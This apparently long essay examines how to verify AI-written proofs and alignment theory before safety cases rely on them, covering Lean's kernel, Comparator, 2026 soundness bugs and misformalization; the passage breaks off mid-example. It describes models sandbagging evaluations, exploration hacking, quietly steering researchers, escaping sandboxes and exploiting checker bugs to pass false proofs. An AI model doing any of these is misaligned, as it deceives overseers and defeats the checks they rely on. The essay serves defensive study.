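# Checking AI-written alignment theory before a safety case relies on it

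## Safety cases, theoretical premises and the plan to have AI supply them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other safety-critical industries have written safety cases for decades. The practice is new for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call the debate about it nascent in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

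A safety case has three parts. The claim is the sentence that people will act on, for example that a company can let a certain model write its internal software without ending up with backdoors (deliberately hidden weaknesses) in the code. The evidence is what the developers have measured or observed. In the argument, the developers break the claim into sub-claims small enough to support one at a time, and explain why the claim follows if all of them hold. For the coding model it might run like this:

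- Claim: the model will not plant backdoors in the company's software.
  - Under this training method, every strategy that a model has no incentive to abandon is an honest one.
  - Training has brought this model to such a strategy.
  - The company's coding tasks are close enough to the training tasks for the strategy to carry over.

Developers can measure whether training has converged and how similar the tasks are. Tests on one model cannot establish the sub-claim about every strategy under the training method, because it covers all the models the method could produce. Somebody has to prove it or argue for it. It is therefore a theoretical premise, a step in a safety case that rests on a theorem, a definition or a general argument rather than a test result. If it is false, measuring convergence does not show that the model is honest, because training that converges on a dishonest strategy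 can give the same measurements.

The example follows a pattern that Pfau (2025) described in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* for the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. The pattern combines a theorem that a training method produces a safety property at equilibrium with data indicating that training reached equilibrium. An equilibrium is a state in which no player in a game can gain by changing strategy alone. Pfau's example is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. He placed this approach between two alternatives. Developers could rely on tests alone, using datasets such as GPQA (hard science questions) and StrongREJECT (harmful requests that a model should refuse), but they would struggle to cover every case in advance. Or they could try to prove that a given model obeys a specification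 on any input, which Pfau called hard but the best one could hope for.

### The dispute over testing

The theorem is needed mainly if tests are not enough, and Pfau thinks they aren't, partly because of coverage and partly because of supervision. He said that developers have no adequate training objective for tasks without human labels, so they train on tasks where they can check the answers and hope that good behaviour carries over to the rest. Tests have the same limit, because people can grade a test only if they can tell a good answer from a bad one. A system more capable than its testers will be most useful on the tasks where they can't tell the difference.

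Testing also assumes that the model does not game the test. In 2024 Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers could not rule out that it was able to deliberately underperform on capability evaluations or undermine monitoring. A low score from such a model could mean that it lacks the capability or that it is hiding it, and more tests of the same kind will not show which.

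OpenAI has argued for a different route, iterative deployment, in which developers release systems in steps and use what goes wrong to improve the next safeguards. In its statement of principles, quoted at length in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI argues that steady release helps safety because people learn about threats from real use. It also allows that the risks of some future model may be unacceptable even relative to its benefits. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote the post under the name thezvi, thought the statement was strong given its assumptions but disagreed with several of them.

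An episode from July 2026 supports both sides. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long-running tasks failed, during limited internal use, in new ways that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access. The company concluded that the experience favoured iterative deployment, but the episode also shows that tests can miss important failures. Which lesson one draws depends mostly on whether the first failure of a new kind will be visible and small enough to recover from, as these failures were. The episode is not evidence about failures that nobody notices or that people cannot undo, which are the cases for which people want theory.

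A theorem applies to everything that satisfies its hypotheses and to nothing else, so a developer who replaces a test suite with a theorem has to worry about whether the trained model satisfies the hypotheses instead of about untested inputs.

### Safety cases in late 2026

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August it had kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold while it assessed model behaviour and validated safeguards in smaller runs.

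OpenAI's proposal asks companies to prepare a structured safety case before frontier reinforcement learning begins. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the safety case and each could veto the run, while the managers in charge of the training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The proposal covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that OpenAI recommends that companies remove training data that rewards a model for cheating, attack their own sandboxes (the sealed environments in which models run) to find gaps, and store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make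 them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz was unsure that the measures would be enough but thought they would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI carried them out in full. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, along with a demand for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. In December its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. They left open who would enforce this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

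So the safety case has become a company procedure. The measures in these accounts are engineering controls, behavioural measurements and management rules, and none of them rests on a theorem. A case built on them can support a claim about a specific model in a specific sandbox under specific monitoring. It gives much less support to a claim about what a model will do once it is more capable than the people and tools watching it.

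Pfau's team at the UK institute starts by drafting a safety case for a system that nobody can yet show to be safe. The team identifies the sub-claims that nobody can support and tries to turn each into a precise theoretical statement or a well-defined evaluation that many groups can work on in parallel, with funding from the institute. One gap is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain behaviours during training so that training never reinforces them. Flattening training curves alone can't show a developer whether the model has reached the equilibrium or is avoiding exploration. Pfau suggested using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies how a model's performance responds to changes in its parameters. If performance stays stable when researchers perturb the weights in some principled way, that might be evidence against exploration hacking. He added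 that the field was "pretty far from such results".

Another gap appears after deployment. Even if researchers consult a model hundreds of times and each answer is reasonable on its own, the model could still be steering them away from a line of research it knows about, or preparing a codebase for a later backdoor. In Pfau's rough formal version of this worry, many different outputs earn a high reward, and the model might use its freedom to choose among them to pursue a side objective. He tentatively proposed a training game whose best outputs would look to a limited class of tests like random choices from all the high-reward solutions, but nobody had defined such a game.

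### AI systems already write theory in quantity

Pfau called many of these approaches somewhat neglected. One hope is that AI systems will do this work, and their results in mathematics during 2026 make that more plausible.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results, and that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation on average. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal, computer-checkable version. Its title gives a lower count because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October over a sign error in a proof. OpenAI also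 revised fourteen others to repair arguments or clarify conditions. It had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about how to publish, but the panel did not endorse the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until outsiders can use the model and replicate the results. His objection doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct, but it matters to anyone predicting how often such a model will be right on a new problem.

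Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a different kind of achievement, because the mathematics was already known and the new part was getting a machine to check every step. The theorem is that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude rewrote a simplified version of that proof in a form that a computer can check, which people had expected to take years. Anthropic reports that the work took 11 days and came to 13 million lines, more than five times the size of the main community library it builds on.

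According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people's only mathematical contribution was the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally commented on priorities. The agents stated and proved 29,511 theorems on the way to the goal, and by checking one another's statements they caught several false ones early.

Off-the-shelf AI agents can also produce more theory than people can read. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a short description of a field and told them to make progress. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimated that they would need months to review this work, and they found no major scientific error in the part they had checked.

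None of this is alignment theory, and applying it there would be a large step. Writing the statement to be proved is a large part of the problem for the gaps that Pfau listed, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem had an agreed statement before anyone started. Some researchers also argue that automated alignment research would produce errors that nobody catches.

### What there is to check

AI systems could supply four kinds of work to a safety case. In the coding example, a proof would establish that only honest strategies are stable under the training method. A formal specification would define "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to work with. A mechanistic explanation would identify which of a model's internal computations produce a given behaviour, such as reporting a security flaw when it finds one. Informal arguments in ordinary prose would support the remaining claims, such as the claim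 that the company's tasks resemble the training tasks.

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, is software in which people or AI systems write statements (including specifications) and proofs in a language strict enough for a machine to check. A proof must include every step, even those a human author would usually skip because a colleague would find them obvious, and the software rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Engineers have used such tools to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems, as Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* recounts.

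The first question about any of this work is whether the derivation is valid, and people are slow to answer it. Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Several mathematicians checked it intensively for two months before a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which took Wiles a year to close. Lean checks formal proofs mechanically, though Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows that a bug outside its core let a nonsense proof pass an ordinary check. Experts still have to read informal work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that this applies to the model's attempts at ten research-level problems.

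A valid proof can prove the wrong statement, so someone must also check that the statement means what its users intended. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) proposes that software check the long proof and a person check the short statement. He warns that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof. A theorem can also differ greatly from what its headline suggests. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI announced a proof, which it had also checked in Lean, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that the proof covers versions of the problem in which an outside force drives the fluid, while most people who speak of the Navier–Stokes problem mean the version without one.

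A correct proof can also rest on assumptions that the real system does not meet. Pfau mentioned proofs that the standard training algorithm converges efficiently when the loss landscape, the surface that training descends, is convex, or shaped roughly like a single bowl. These proofs are undisputed and well understood, but developers usually cannot apply them to today's models, whose loss landscapes are not convex. A proof assistant cannot check the modelling assumption that a mathematical object matches the real system in the respects that matter, because it has no access to that system.

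It also matters who did the checking. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes how, on 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results in a 249-page document, each with a formal proof that outsiders can re-check by machine. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal model found the arguments, people wrote them up with the same model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. An outsider who reruns Lean no longer has to trust the model about the proof steps. Whether the Lean statement matches the published claim is still a matter of judgement, and if the only judge is the model that wrote both, one misunderstanding could go unnoticed at every stage. In a safety case, the judge might be the system under assessment or an earlier model used to check its successor.

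## How a proof checker tests an AI-written proof

Lean checks a proof in stages, and a very small theorem is enough to follow them. This one states that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true:

```lean
theorem and_flip (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line names the theorem and gives its statement. `Prop` marks p and q as propositions, `∧` means "and", and the arrow means "implies". The other two lines are tactics, which are instructions for building a proof. `intro h` assumes p ∧ q and calls the assumption h. `exact` then supplies a proof of q ∧ p, made from the right half of h followed by the left half.

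Tactics are programs. Some are long and intricate, and anyone can write new ones, so Lean's design does not depend on their being correct. Lean runs them during elaboration, the step that turns source text into a proof term. A proof term is a single expression in a much smaller language that leaves nothing implicit. Here it amounts to this:

```lean
fun (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) => @And.intro q p h.right h.left
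```

The kernel, the small part of Lean that decides whether to accept a proof, checks only the term. Lean's logic treats every proposition as a type, in the sense in which programmers speak of types such as "integer" or "text", and a proof of the proposition is an object of that type. A proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Checking a proof is then much like checking that a program never uses a piece of text where it needs an integer. For `and_flip` the kernel works through four steps:

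1. `And.intro q p` builds a proof of q ∧ p. It needs a proof of q and a proof of p, in that order.
2. Since h is a proof of p ∧ q, `h.right` is a proof of q and `h.left` is a proof of p, so both fit.
3. The whole term is therefore a function that takes any two propositions p and q and a proof of p ∧ q, and returns a proof of q ∧ p.
4. That is the type that the first line of the theorem declared, so the kernel accepts the term.

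Swapping the two halves would put a proof of p in the first slot, which needs a proof of q, and Lean would reject the file. The kernel's check does not depend on who wrote the proof or what the theorem is called, so it would accept the same three lines under the name `model_is_honest`.

Real proof terms quickly become too long to read. In Breitner's *Lean Kernel Arena* (2026), a discussion thread among Lean developers, James Hanson mentioned that a one-line fact about adding natural numbers was 572 lines long when he exported it with the definitions it uses.

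After the kernel accepts a theorem, a reviewer still needs to read the list of axioms it depends on. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. `and_flip` uses none. Much of ordinary mathematics uses three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, which Lean's developers regard as harmless. Any other axiom needs an explanation, because an author can declare any statement an axiom, including the one they were supposed to prove. Authors can also write `sorry` in place of an unfinished proof, and Lean records the gap as an axiom called `sorryAx`. If a theorem relies on an unfinished lemma elsewhere in the project, the editor still marks the theorem with the blue double tick for a finished proof, and the gap shows only in the list of axioms.

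### Trusting the checker instead of the author

The split between tactics and kernel follows the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. A proof assistant meets it if it writes out complete proofs that a small, independent program can check. If a careless or dishonest author's tactics produce a bad proof term, the checker rejects it, so a false theorem can get through only if the checker itself has a fault. The checker should be small so that people can inspect all of it, and independent so that anyone who distrusts it can write another.

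*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers and automated provers worked out which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws imply which others, about 22 million yes-or-no questions. Human moderators had reviewed contributions to earlier mass collaborations, but no team of moderators could have reviewed this many. The organisers instead required every mathematical contribution to be written in Lean, which checks proofs by computer, so nobody had to assess the competence of the person or program that produced it. Most answers followed from others, and only 10,657 of the implications that hold needed their own proof. The hardest question took several months and a little over 4,000 lines of Lean.

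Other proof assistants, including Isabelle and HOL Light, get similar protection from the LCF architecture, which doesn't require them to keep a proof term. The programming language ensures that only the kernel's functions can create an object of the type "theorem". Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, compared the two designs and pointed out that neither takes account of how a person would read the proof. He wrote that an independent checker is still a large amount of code and that sceptical readers will want assurances that don't depend on computers, so he wanted people to write legible proofs. AI systems could write them too, but in a proof of 13 million lines, the length of Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, legibility helps only a reader who knows which part to look at.

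The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to be a real proof. In Lean, it includes the logic, the kernel's code, the compiler and runtime underneath the kernel, the library for arithmetic on very large numbers, the operating system and the hardware. A soundness bug is a fault that lets the checker accept a proof of a false statement. In principle, one such bug is enough to make every theorem worthless, because every statement follows from `False`, a proposition that should have no proof. People who hunt for soundness bugs therefore try to make a checker accept a proof of `False`.

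### The procedure for a possibly dishonest proof

In the same post, Paulson imagined a contractor who cuts corners on a verified operating system and hides it, perhaps by tampering with how the proof assistant displays formulas. He thought that designing a proof assistant to withstand such people "smacks of paranoia". Lean's developers now plan for such people. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It classes all un-reviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For an honest author, checking the blue ticks and the list of axioms is usually enough. The manual reserves its strictest check for high-risk cases, such as unaligned AI.

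A tool called lean4checker lies between the two. It rereads the files that Lean stored when it built the project and replays every proof through the kernel. This catches theorems that a tactic added to Lean's records without a check. It does not catch an author who uses Lean's flexible notation to change what the statement means, and it assumes that nobody has tampered with the format of the stored files. Jason Rute added in Breitner's thread that lean4checker doesn't check axioms or detect that the theorem in question has disappeared from the file. SafeVerify, another tool for judging submitted proofs, catches more of these problems, but Rute noted that Hanson had recently found attacks that work on SafeVerify and fail on Comparator.

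Comparator is the strictest option. The organisation that develops Lean wrote it for mathematics competitions in which AI systems submit proofs, and Lean's *Comparator* documents how it works. If a developer wanted to check the theorem from the coding example, that only honest strategies are stable under a training method, the procedure would go like this:

1. People on the developer's side write a challenge file. It contains the definitions of the training method, of "stable" and of "honest", followed by the statement of the theorem, with `sorry` where the proof should be.
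2. The AI system supplies a solution file, which states the same theorem and adds a proof.
3. The developer lists the theorems to check and the axioms the proof may use, normally the three standard ones.
4. Comparator builds each file inside a sandbox. This is necessary because a Lean file can run any code its author likes while Lean elaborates it, including code that reads and writes files on the machine.
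5. A separate program exports the resulting statements and proof terms as plain data. Comparator works from this export, because Lean's own compiled files could themselves carry an attack.
6. Comparator confirms that every definition behind the statement is the same in both files and that the proof uses no axiom outside the list. It then replays the whole solution through Lean's kernel and, if the developer has switched the option on, through nanoda, a second kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language.

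If Comparator accepts, then the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, uses only permitted axioms and has passed the kernel. The documentation attaches six conditions to this guarantee:

- The user controls or trusts everything that the challenge file imports, directly or indirectly, and the project's build settings.
- The user has not already compiled the solution or any other suspect file, since doing so might have altered the challenge.
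- The user has installed the sandbox program and the export program.
- The sandbox works, and the solution does not exploit a bug to escape from it.
- Lean's kernel is correct or, with nanoda switched on, at least one of the two kernels is.
- The user is not running the check from a privileged account.

The sandbox condition may be the hardest to meet if the author is a very capable AI system. The sandbox relies on the operating system and the hardware, and the documentation's recommended command already includes a workaround for a known weakness. A user can avoid relying on the sandbox by getting a pre-built copy of the solution from elsewhere, so the checking machine never has to run the author's code.

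The condition about kernels is weaker than it looks. The documentation's sample settings leave nanoda off, so a user who copies them relies on Lean's kernel alone.

The Lean Language Reference also assumes that Lean's logic is sound, that Comparator's code is correct and that the challenge file contains no human error. Comparator can't guard against errors in the challenge file.

A challenge can also leave a definition blank for the author to fill in, which lets the author cheat without exploiting a bug. In Lean's example, the challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, is true. The author is supposed to fill the blank with "true" or "false" and prove that the answer is correct, but can instead fill it with the Riemann hypothesis and trivially prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this, so the documentation requires a further check,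 possibly by a person, on every solution to such a challenge. A developer who let the AI system define "honest" would create the same risk.

### The faults of 2026

Until recently soundness bugs were rare finds by specialists. During 2026 AI systems began to find them in numbers.

In March, Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to look for faults in several proof checkers. The model produced seven proofs of `False` in Rocq and some in unofficial Lean checkers, but none in Lean's official kernel. The result was encouraging for Lean's kernel, but it showed only that one model had failed to find a fault, and stronger models soon followed.

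On 22 July Lean's developers released a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel had failed to check one kind of definition for variables that refer to nothing. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could use the bug to prove any statement, but only with code running in the same process as the kernel. Such code could already cheat in cruder ways. The bug did not affect Comparator, which does not run the author's code in the same process as the kernel.

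The next one did get past Comparator. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Extensive testing has found no exception. Kumar's disproof had no gaps marked `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a version of nanoda accepted it.

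Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published a postmortem on 1 August. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes most of its technical account. The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. The definition of an inductive type lists the ways to build its members. The type is nested if its definition places it inside another type, as in a tree whose branches are a list of trees. To process a nested type, the kernel first generates a simpler auxiliary type. This step dropped any parameter the definition didn't use before the kernel had checked that parameter, so someone could hide an ill-formed expression there. Lean's ordinary front end does check these parameters, so the attack had to pass the definition directly to the kernel.

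Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix an hour later. According to de Moura, the mistake was in Lean's implementation, not its logic.

Nanoda, Bailey's checker, did not have this bug because it checked the spot that Lean's kernel skipped. But an older version failed to verify a name in a different kind of expression, and it wrongly accepted an expression of that kind in the proof. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda fault, and it had been fixed, about a week before the Lean report. Kumar's proof had passed a copy of nanoda that was a week out of date. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had simply become available.

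De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs. That is fair, but Comparator's documentation requires at least one of the two kernels to be correct, and neither was for anyone who had not updated nanoda that week. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that one proof can be written to exploit unrelated bugs in both programs, and urges anyone who handles malicious proofs to update both. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists the fault as an ordinary software vulnerability, with a severity of 6.8 out of 10.

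In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, Paulson wrote that people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and that for all he knew somebody would find a monstrous new one the next day.

More did turn up within weeks. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), released on 10 August, lists four further actual or possible soundness bugs besides the two from July, and one of the four affected Comparator. Then Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three routes to a proof of `False` that he had found using the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) gives the fixes, released on 21 August, along with one for an outdated arithmetic library. The other checkers fared differently from one fault to the next:

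| Fault | Fix released | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel misjudged some types that can turn out to be propositions | 10 August | Running nanoda as well protected Comparator users |
| The kernel stored the results of equality tests in a way that made later answers depend on the order of earlier questions | 21 August | Nanoda caught both known exploits |
| The kernel's test for whether something is a proposition gave a wrong answer where it should have rejected the input | 21 August | Nanoda accepted the false proof; the developers believe that lean4lean, a third checker, does not have the fault |
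| A counter used in managing memory could overflow and corrupt data | 21 August | Nanoda was unaffected, since it does not use Lean's runtime |
| Old versions of the large-number library could give wrong results in rare cases | 21 August | Checkers that do not use the library would catch the error |

The last two faults were in the trusted base but outside the logical rules that people usually mean when they call a kernel small. Official Linux releases of Lean had shipped with the old arithmetic library, and reading every line of the kernel would not have revealed the problem. Exploiting the counter required a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

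The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) stresses that Selsam's attacks need deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources and not for people checking their own work. A safety case that uses an AI-written theorem relies on a proof from an untrusted source. An honest AI system is unlikely to produce such an attack by accident, and the kernel will reject proofs that contain its ordinary mistakes. The 2026 faults therefore give little reason to doubt the large body of honest mathematics in Lean. They matter if the AI system that wrote the proof was searching for faults, or if its training rewarded whatever the checker accepts.

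The September finding by Trail of Bits, the nonsense proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, relied on a Lean shortcut called native evaluation, not on a kernel fault. With this shortcut, Lean compiles a calculation, runs it and trusts the result. For one string-handling function, the compiled code and the logical definition gave different answers in an extreme case, which led to a contradiction. The company found the bug while testing GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and repaired the remaining mismatch within five days.

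With its usual settings, Comparator would have rejected this proof, because native evaluation adds an extra axiom to those the proof depends on. Independent checkers cannot check the results of native evaluation, since they have no access to Lean's compiler. A safety case should not rest on a proof that uses native evaluation, even though it is convenient for long calculations.

### More checkers, and checkers with proofs

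After the July bug, Lean's developers promised to invest in more tests and more independent checkers. The number of checkers has grown quickly. Breitner counted five in February 2026. By 28 November there were 36 entries in Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs Lean checkers on a common set of valid and invalid exported proofs. The entries were written in languages including COBOL, TeX and x86 assembly. Fifteen of them, including Lean's official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, rejected all 97 invalid proofs.

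Proof checkers are fast enough to run several on the same proof. The largest test made up of valid proofs is mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. Lean's official kernel needs about 34 minutes of processor time to check it, and the fastest checker tested needs about one minute.

Several of the 36 entries are versions of the same program, such as the official kernel and its nightly build, so they are not independent checks. Others may share mistakes because the people who wrote them learned the rules from the same place. When someone asked in January whether a certain check was part of the rules, Breitner answered that there was little to use as a specification except the official kernel. A programmer who copies the kernel's behaviour will copy its errors too. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean, which descends directly from the official kernel's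 code, as "not really an independent implementation". lean4lean shared the July fault, but it seems to have avoided one of the August faults that affected nanoda, so a checker derived from the kernel can still catch something that an independent one misses.

The 97 tests are also a record of known faults in proof checkers. A perfect score means a checker has none of those faults, but it is much weaker evidence about faults nobody has found yet.

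Another approach is to make the kernel do less or check its own output. The August releases added tests of objects that the kernel had generated itself and previously accepted without checking them. Breitner also wrote lean-inductive-models, which translates inductive types, the source of the July fault, into simpler constructions and checks those. It caught both exploits of the equality fault in the table.

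The most ambitious defence is a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Candle, which Kumar co-wrote, is a version of HOL Light with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid theorems, and the proof covers the machine code that runs. A fault like the one in July would contradict that proof. But Candle works in higher-order logic, which is simpler than Lean's logic, and it can't check a Lean proof directly. An AI system would have to write its proof for Candle, without mathlib to build on, or somebody would have to build a reliable translator from Lean.

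Mario Carneiro and others are trying to do for Lean what Candle did for HOL Light. Lean4lean is written in Lean, and they are proving it correct in Lean, within the general limits on what a system can prove about its own reliability. Nested inductive types, the part that failed in July, are among the last pieces missing from the proof. The proof will also have to deal with parts of Lean's logic that are defined only by what the official kernel accepts.

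### The von Hippel wager

None of these defences rules out a new fault, so it matters whether people would notice a false proof that had passed every checker. Max von Hippel, who has worked in formal methods and security, has a $256 bet on this with a colleague who writes and reviews Lean code for the Mathlib Initiative. Von Hippel wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it on the community's forum, and the flaw still takes at least 48 hours to discover. The flaw can be an exploited bug or a formal statement whose meaning subtly differs from what its author claims.

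Von Hippel argues that Lean is attractive for reinforcement learning because it gives a clear verdict on every attempt, and that models trained by reinforcement learning regularly find ways to cheat. The set-up he worries about already exists for evaluation, in a benchmark run by Lean that counts a problem as solved if and only if Comparator accepts the solution. He thinks a model that learned to get around both the kernel and its developers' monitors could probably fool many people too. He wonders whether some of the bugs that OpenAI reported were found because a model was cheating in training. Lean's release notes credit adversarial testing for the three that Selsam reported, which suggests that someone was looking for them on purpose.

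His colleague expects more soundness bugs, and he expects AI systems to find them and some of those systems to cheat. But he bets that the cheating won't go undetected for two days, because an exploit has to look normal under every kind of inspection, and there are many. For example, if the malformed definition from the Collatz proof is written as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Code that interferes with elaboration has to call a few distinctive functions, which people can search for. And the exported proof is inert data, so experts can load it into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it for as long as they like without running any of the author's code.

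The Collatz episode supports the colleague's view. Von Hippel accepts that anyone who reviewed that proof, including Claude, could see it was a cheat. The proof was also short, and both men worry more about an exploit buried in an enormous one. An AI system can now write a proof many millions of lines long. The colleague also admits that he gave little thought to errors in the trusted statement, although those count under the terms of the bet.

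A theorem for a safety case would probably get less scrutiny than the bet assumes. A disproof of Collatz is sensational, so experienced readers immediately looked for the trick. A lemma about which strategies are stable under some training method would not arouse the same suspicion. It might have three or four readers, all hoping it is true and with a release date in mind. I would then expect the checkers to matter more than the readers, so it makes sense to run several current ones and keep the exported proof. The team can then recheck it whenever someone repairs a kernel. In the summer of 2026, this would have meant rechecking it four times in about a month.

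## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Even if every kernel works and nobody has tampered with the proof, the theorem can mean something other than what its readers believe. A misformalization is a formal statement that differs in meaning from the claim its author wanted to express. A kernel cannot detect one, because it checks the proof term against the statement in the file, while the intended claim is in a paper or in somebody's head. Comparator cannot detect one either, because it treats the human-written challenge file as correct. In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026) tell control engineers that once they trust the kernel, their remaining task is to make sure that the statement matches the claim.

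A sound kernel gives some indirect protection against mistakes in the formal statement. It never accepts a proof of a false statement, so if a mistake makes the statement false, every attempt to prove it fails and someone eventually asks why. The dangerous mistakes leave the statement true but weaker than the intended claim, which makes the proof easier and gives no sign of a problem.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the extreme value theorem to illustrate how a mistake in formalization can make a statement either false or trivially true. The theorem says that every continuous function on a nonempty compact set (on the real line, a closed and bounded one) attains a maximum. If the formal statement omits the requirement that the set be nonempty, it is false, because a function on the empty set has no maximum. If two quantifiers are swapped, the statement becomes "for every point y there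 is a point x where the function is at least as high as it is at y", which is true of any function, since x can be y itself. A prover would get stuck on the first version and prove the second in one line.

### Five common mistakes

- A missing hypothesis. A textbook exercise on linear maps holds for finite-dimensional spaces, and its Lean version in ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems for testing provers, leaves that condition out. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, give this and many similar cases.
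- A wrong type. Unless the author specifies otherwise, Lean treats the 3 and the 2 in `3/2` as natural numbers and rounds the result down. Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, give the example of an AI that tries to formalize 3/2 = 1.5, omits the type and produces 3/2 = 1, which Lean can prove. Subtraction has the same trap: among natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0.
- A weakened conclusion. A paper on arithmetic progressions claims that a single constant works for every set A and every number N. In the Lean version the constant may depend on A and N, as Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, point out. In alignment, the same slip would turn one error bound for all models into a separate bound for each model, which could be uselessly large.
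- An altered definition. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems, lists eleven suspicious patterns to search for. In one of them, the file defines the central concept as `True`. Every object then has the property, and someone who reads only the theorem won't notice.
- Contradictory hypotheses. An early problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, needed a smallest period. Its Lean version ruled out every smaller period, although Lean's definition made at least one of them automatic. No object could meet the hypotheses, so a prover could derive any conclusion from them.

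A theorem with contradictory hypotheses is vacuous. It is true, but it tells us nothing, because it applies to nothing.

### A shutdown theorem about no agents

Suppose a developer wants a theorem that a certain kind of agent shuts down when its operator orders it to, and an AI system supplies one. In its model, the operator either stays quiet or gives the order to halt, and the agent either works or stops. The agent attaches a value to each action in each situation and takes the action it values most. The theorem covers every agent that meets three conditions:

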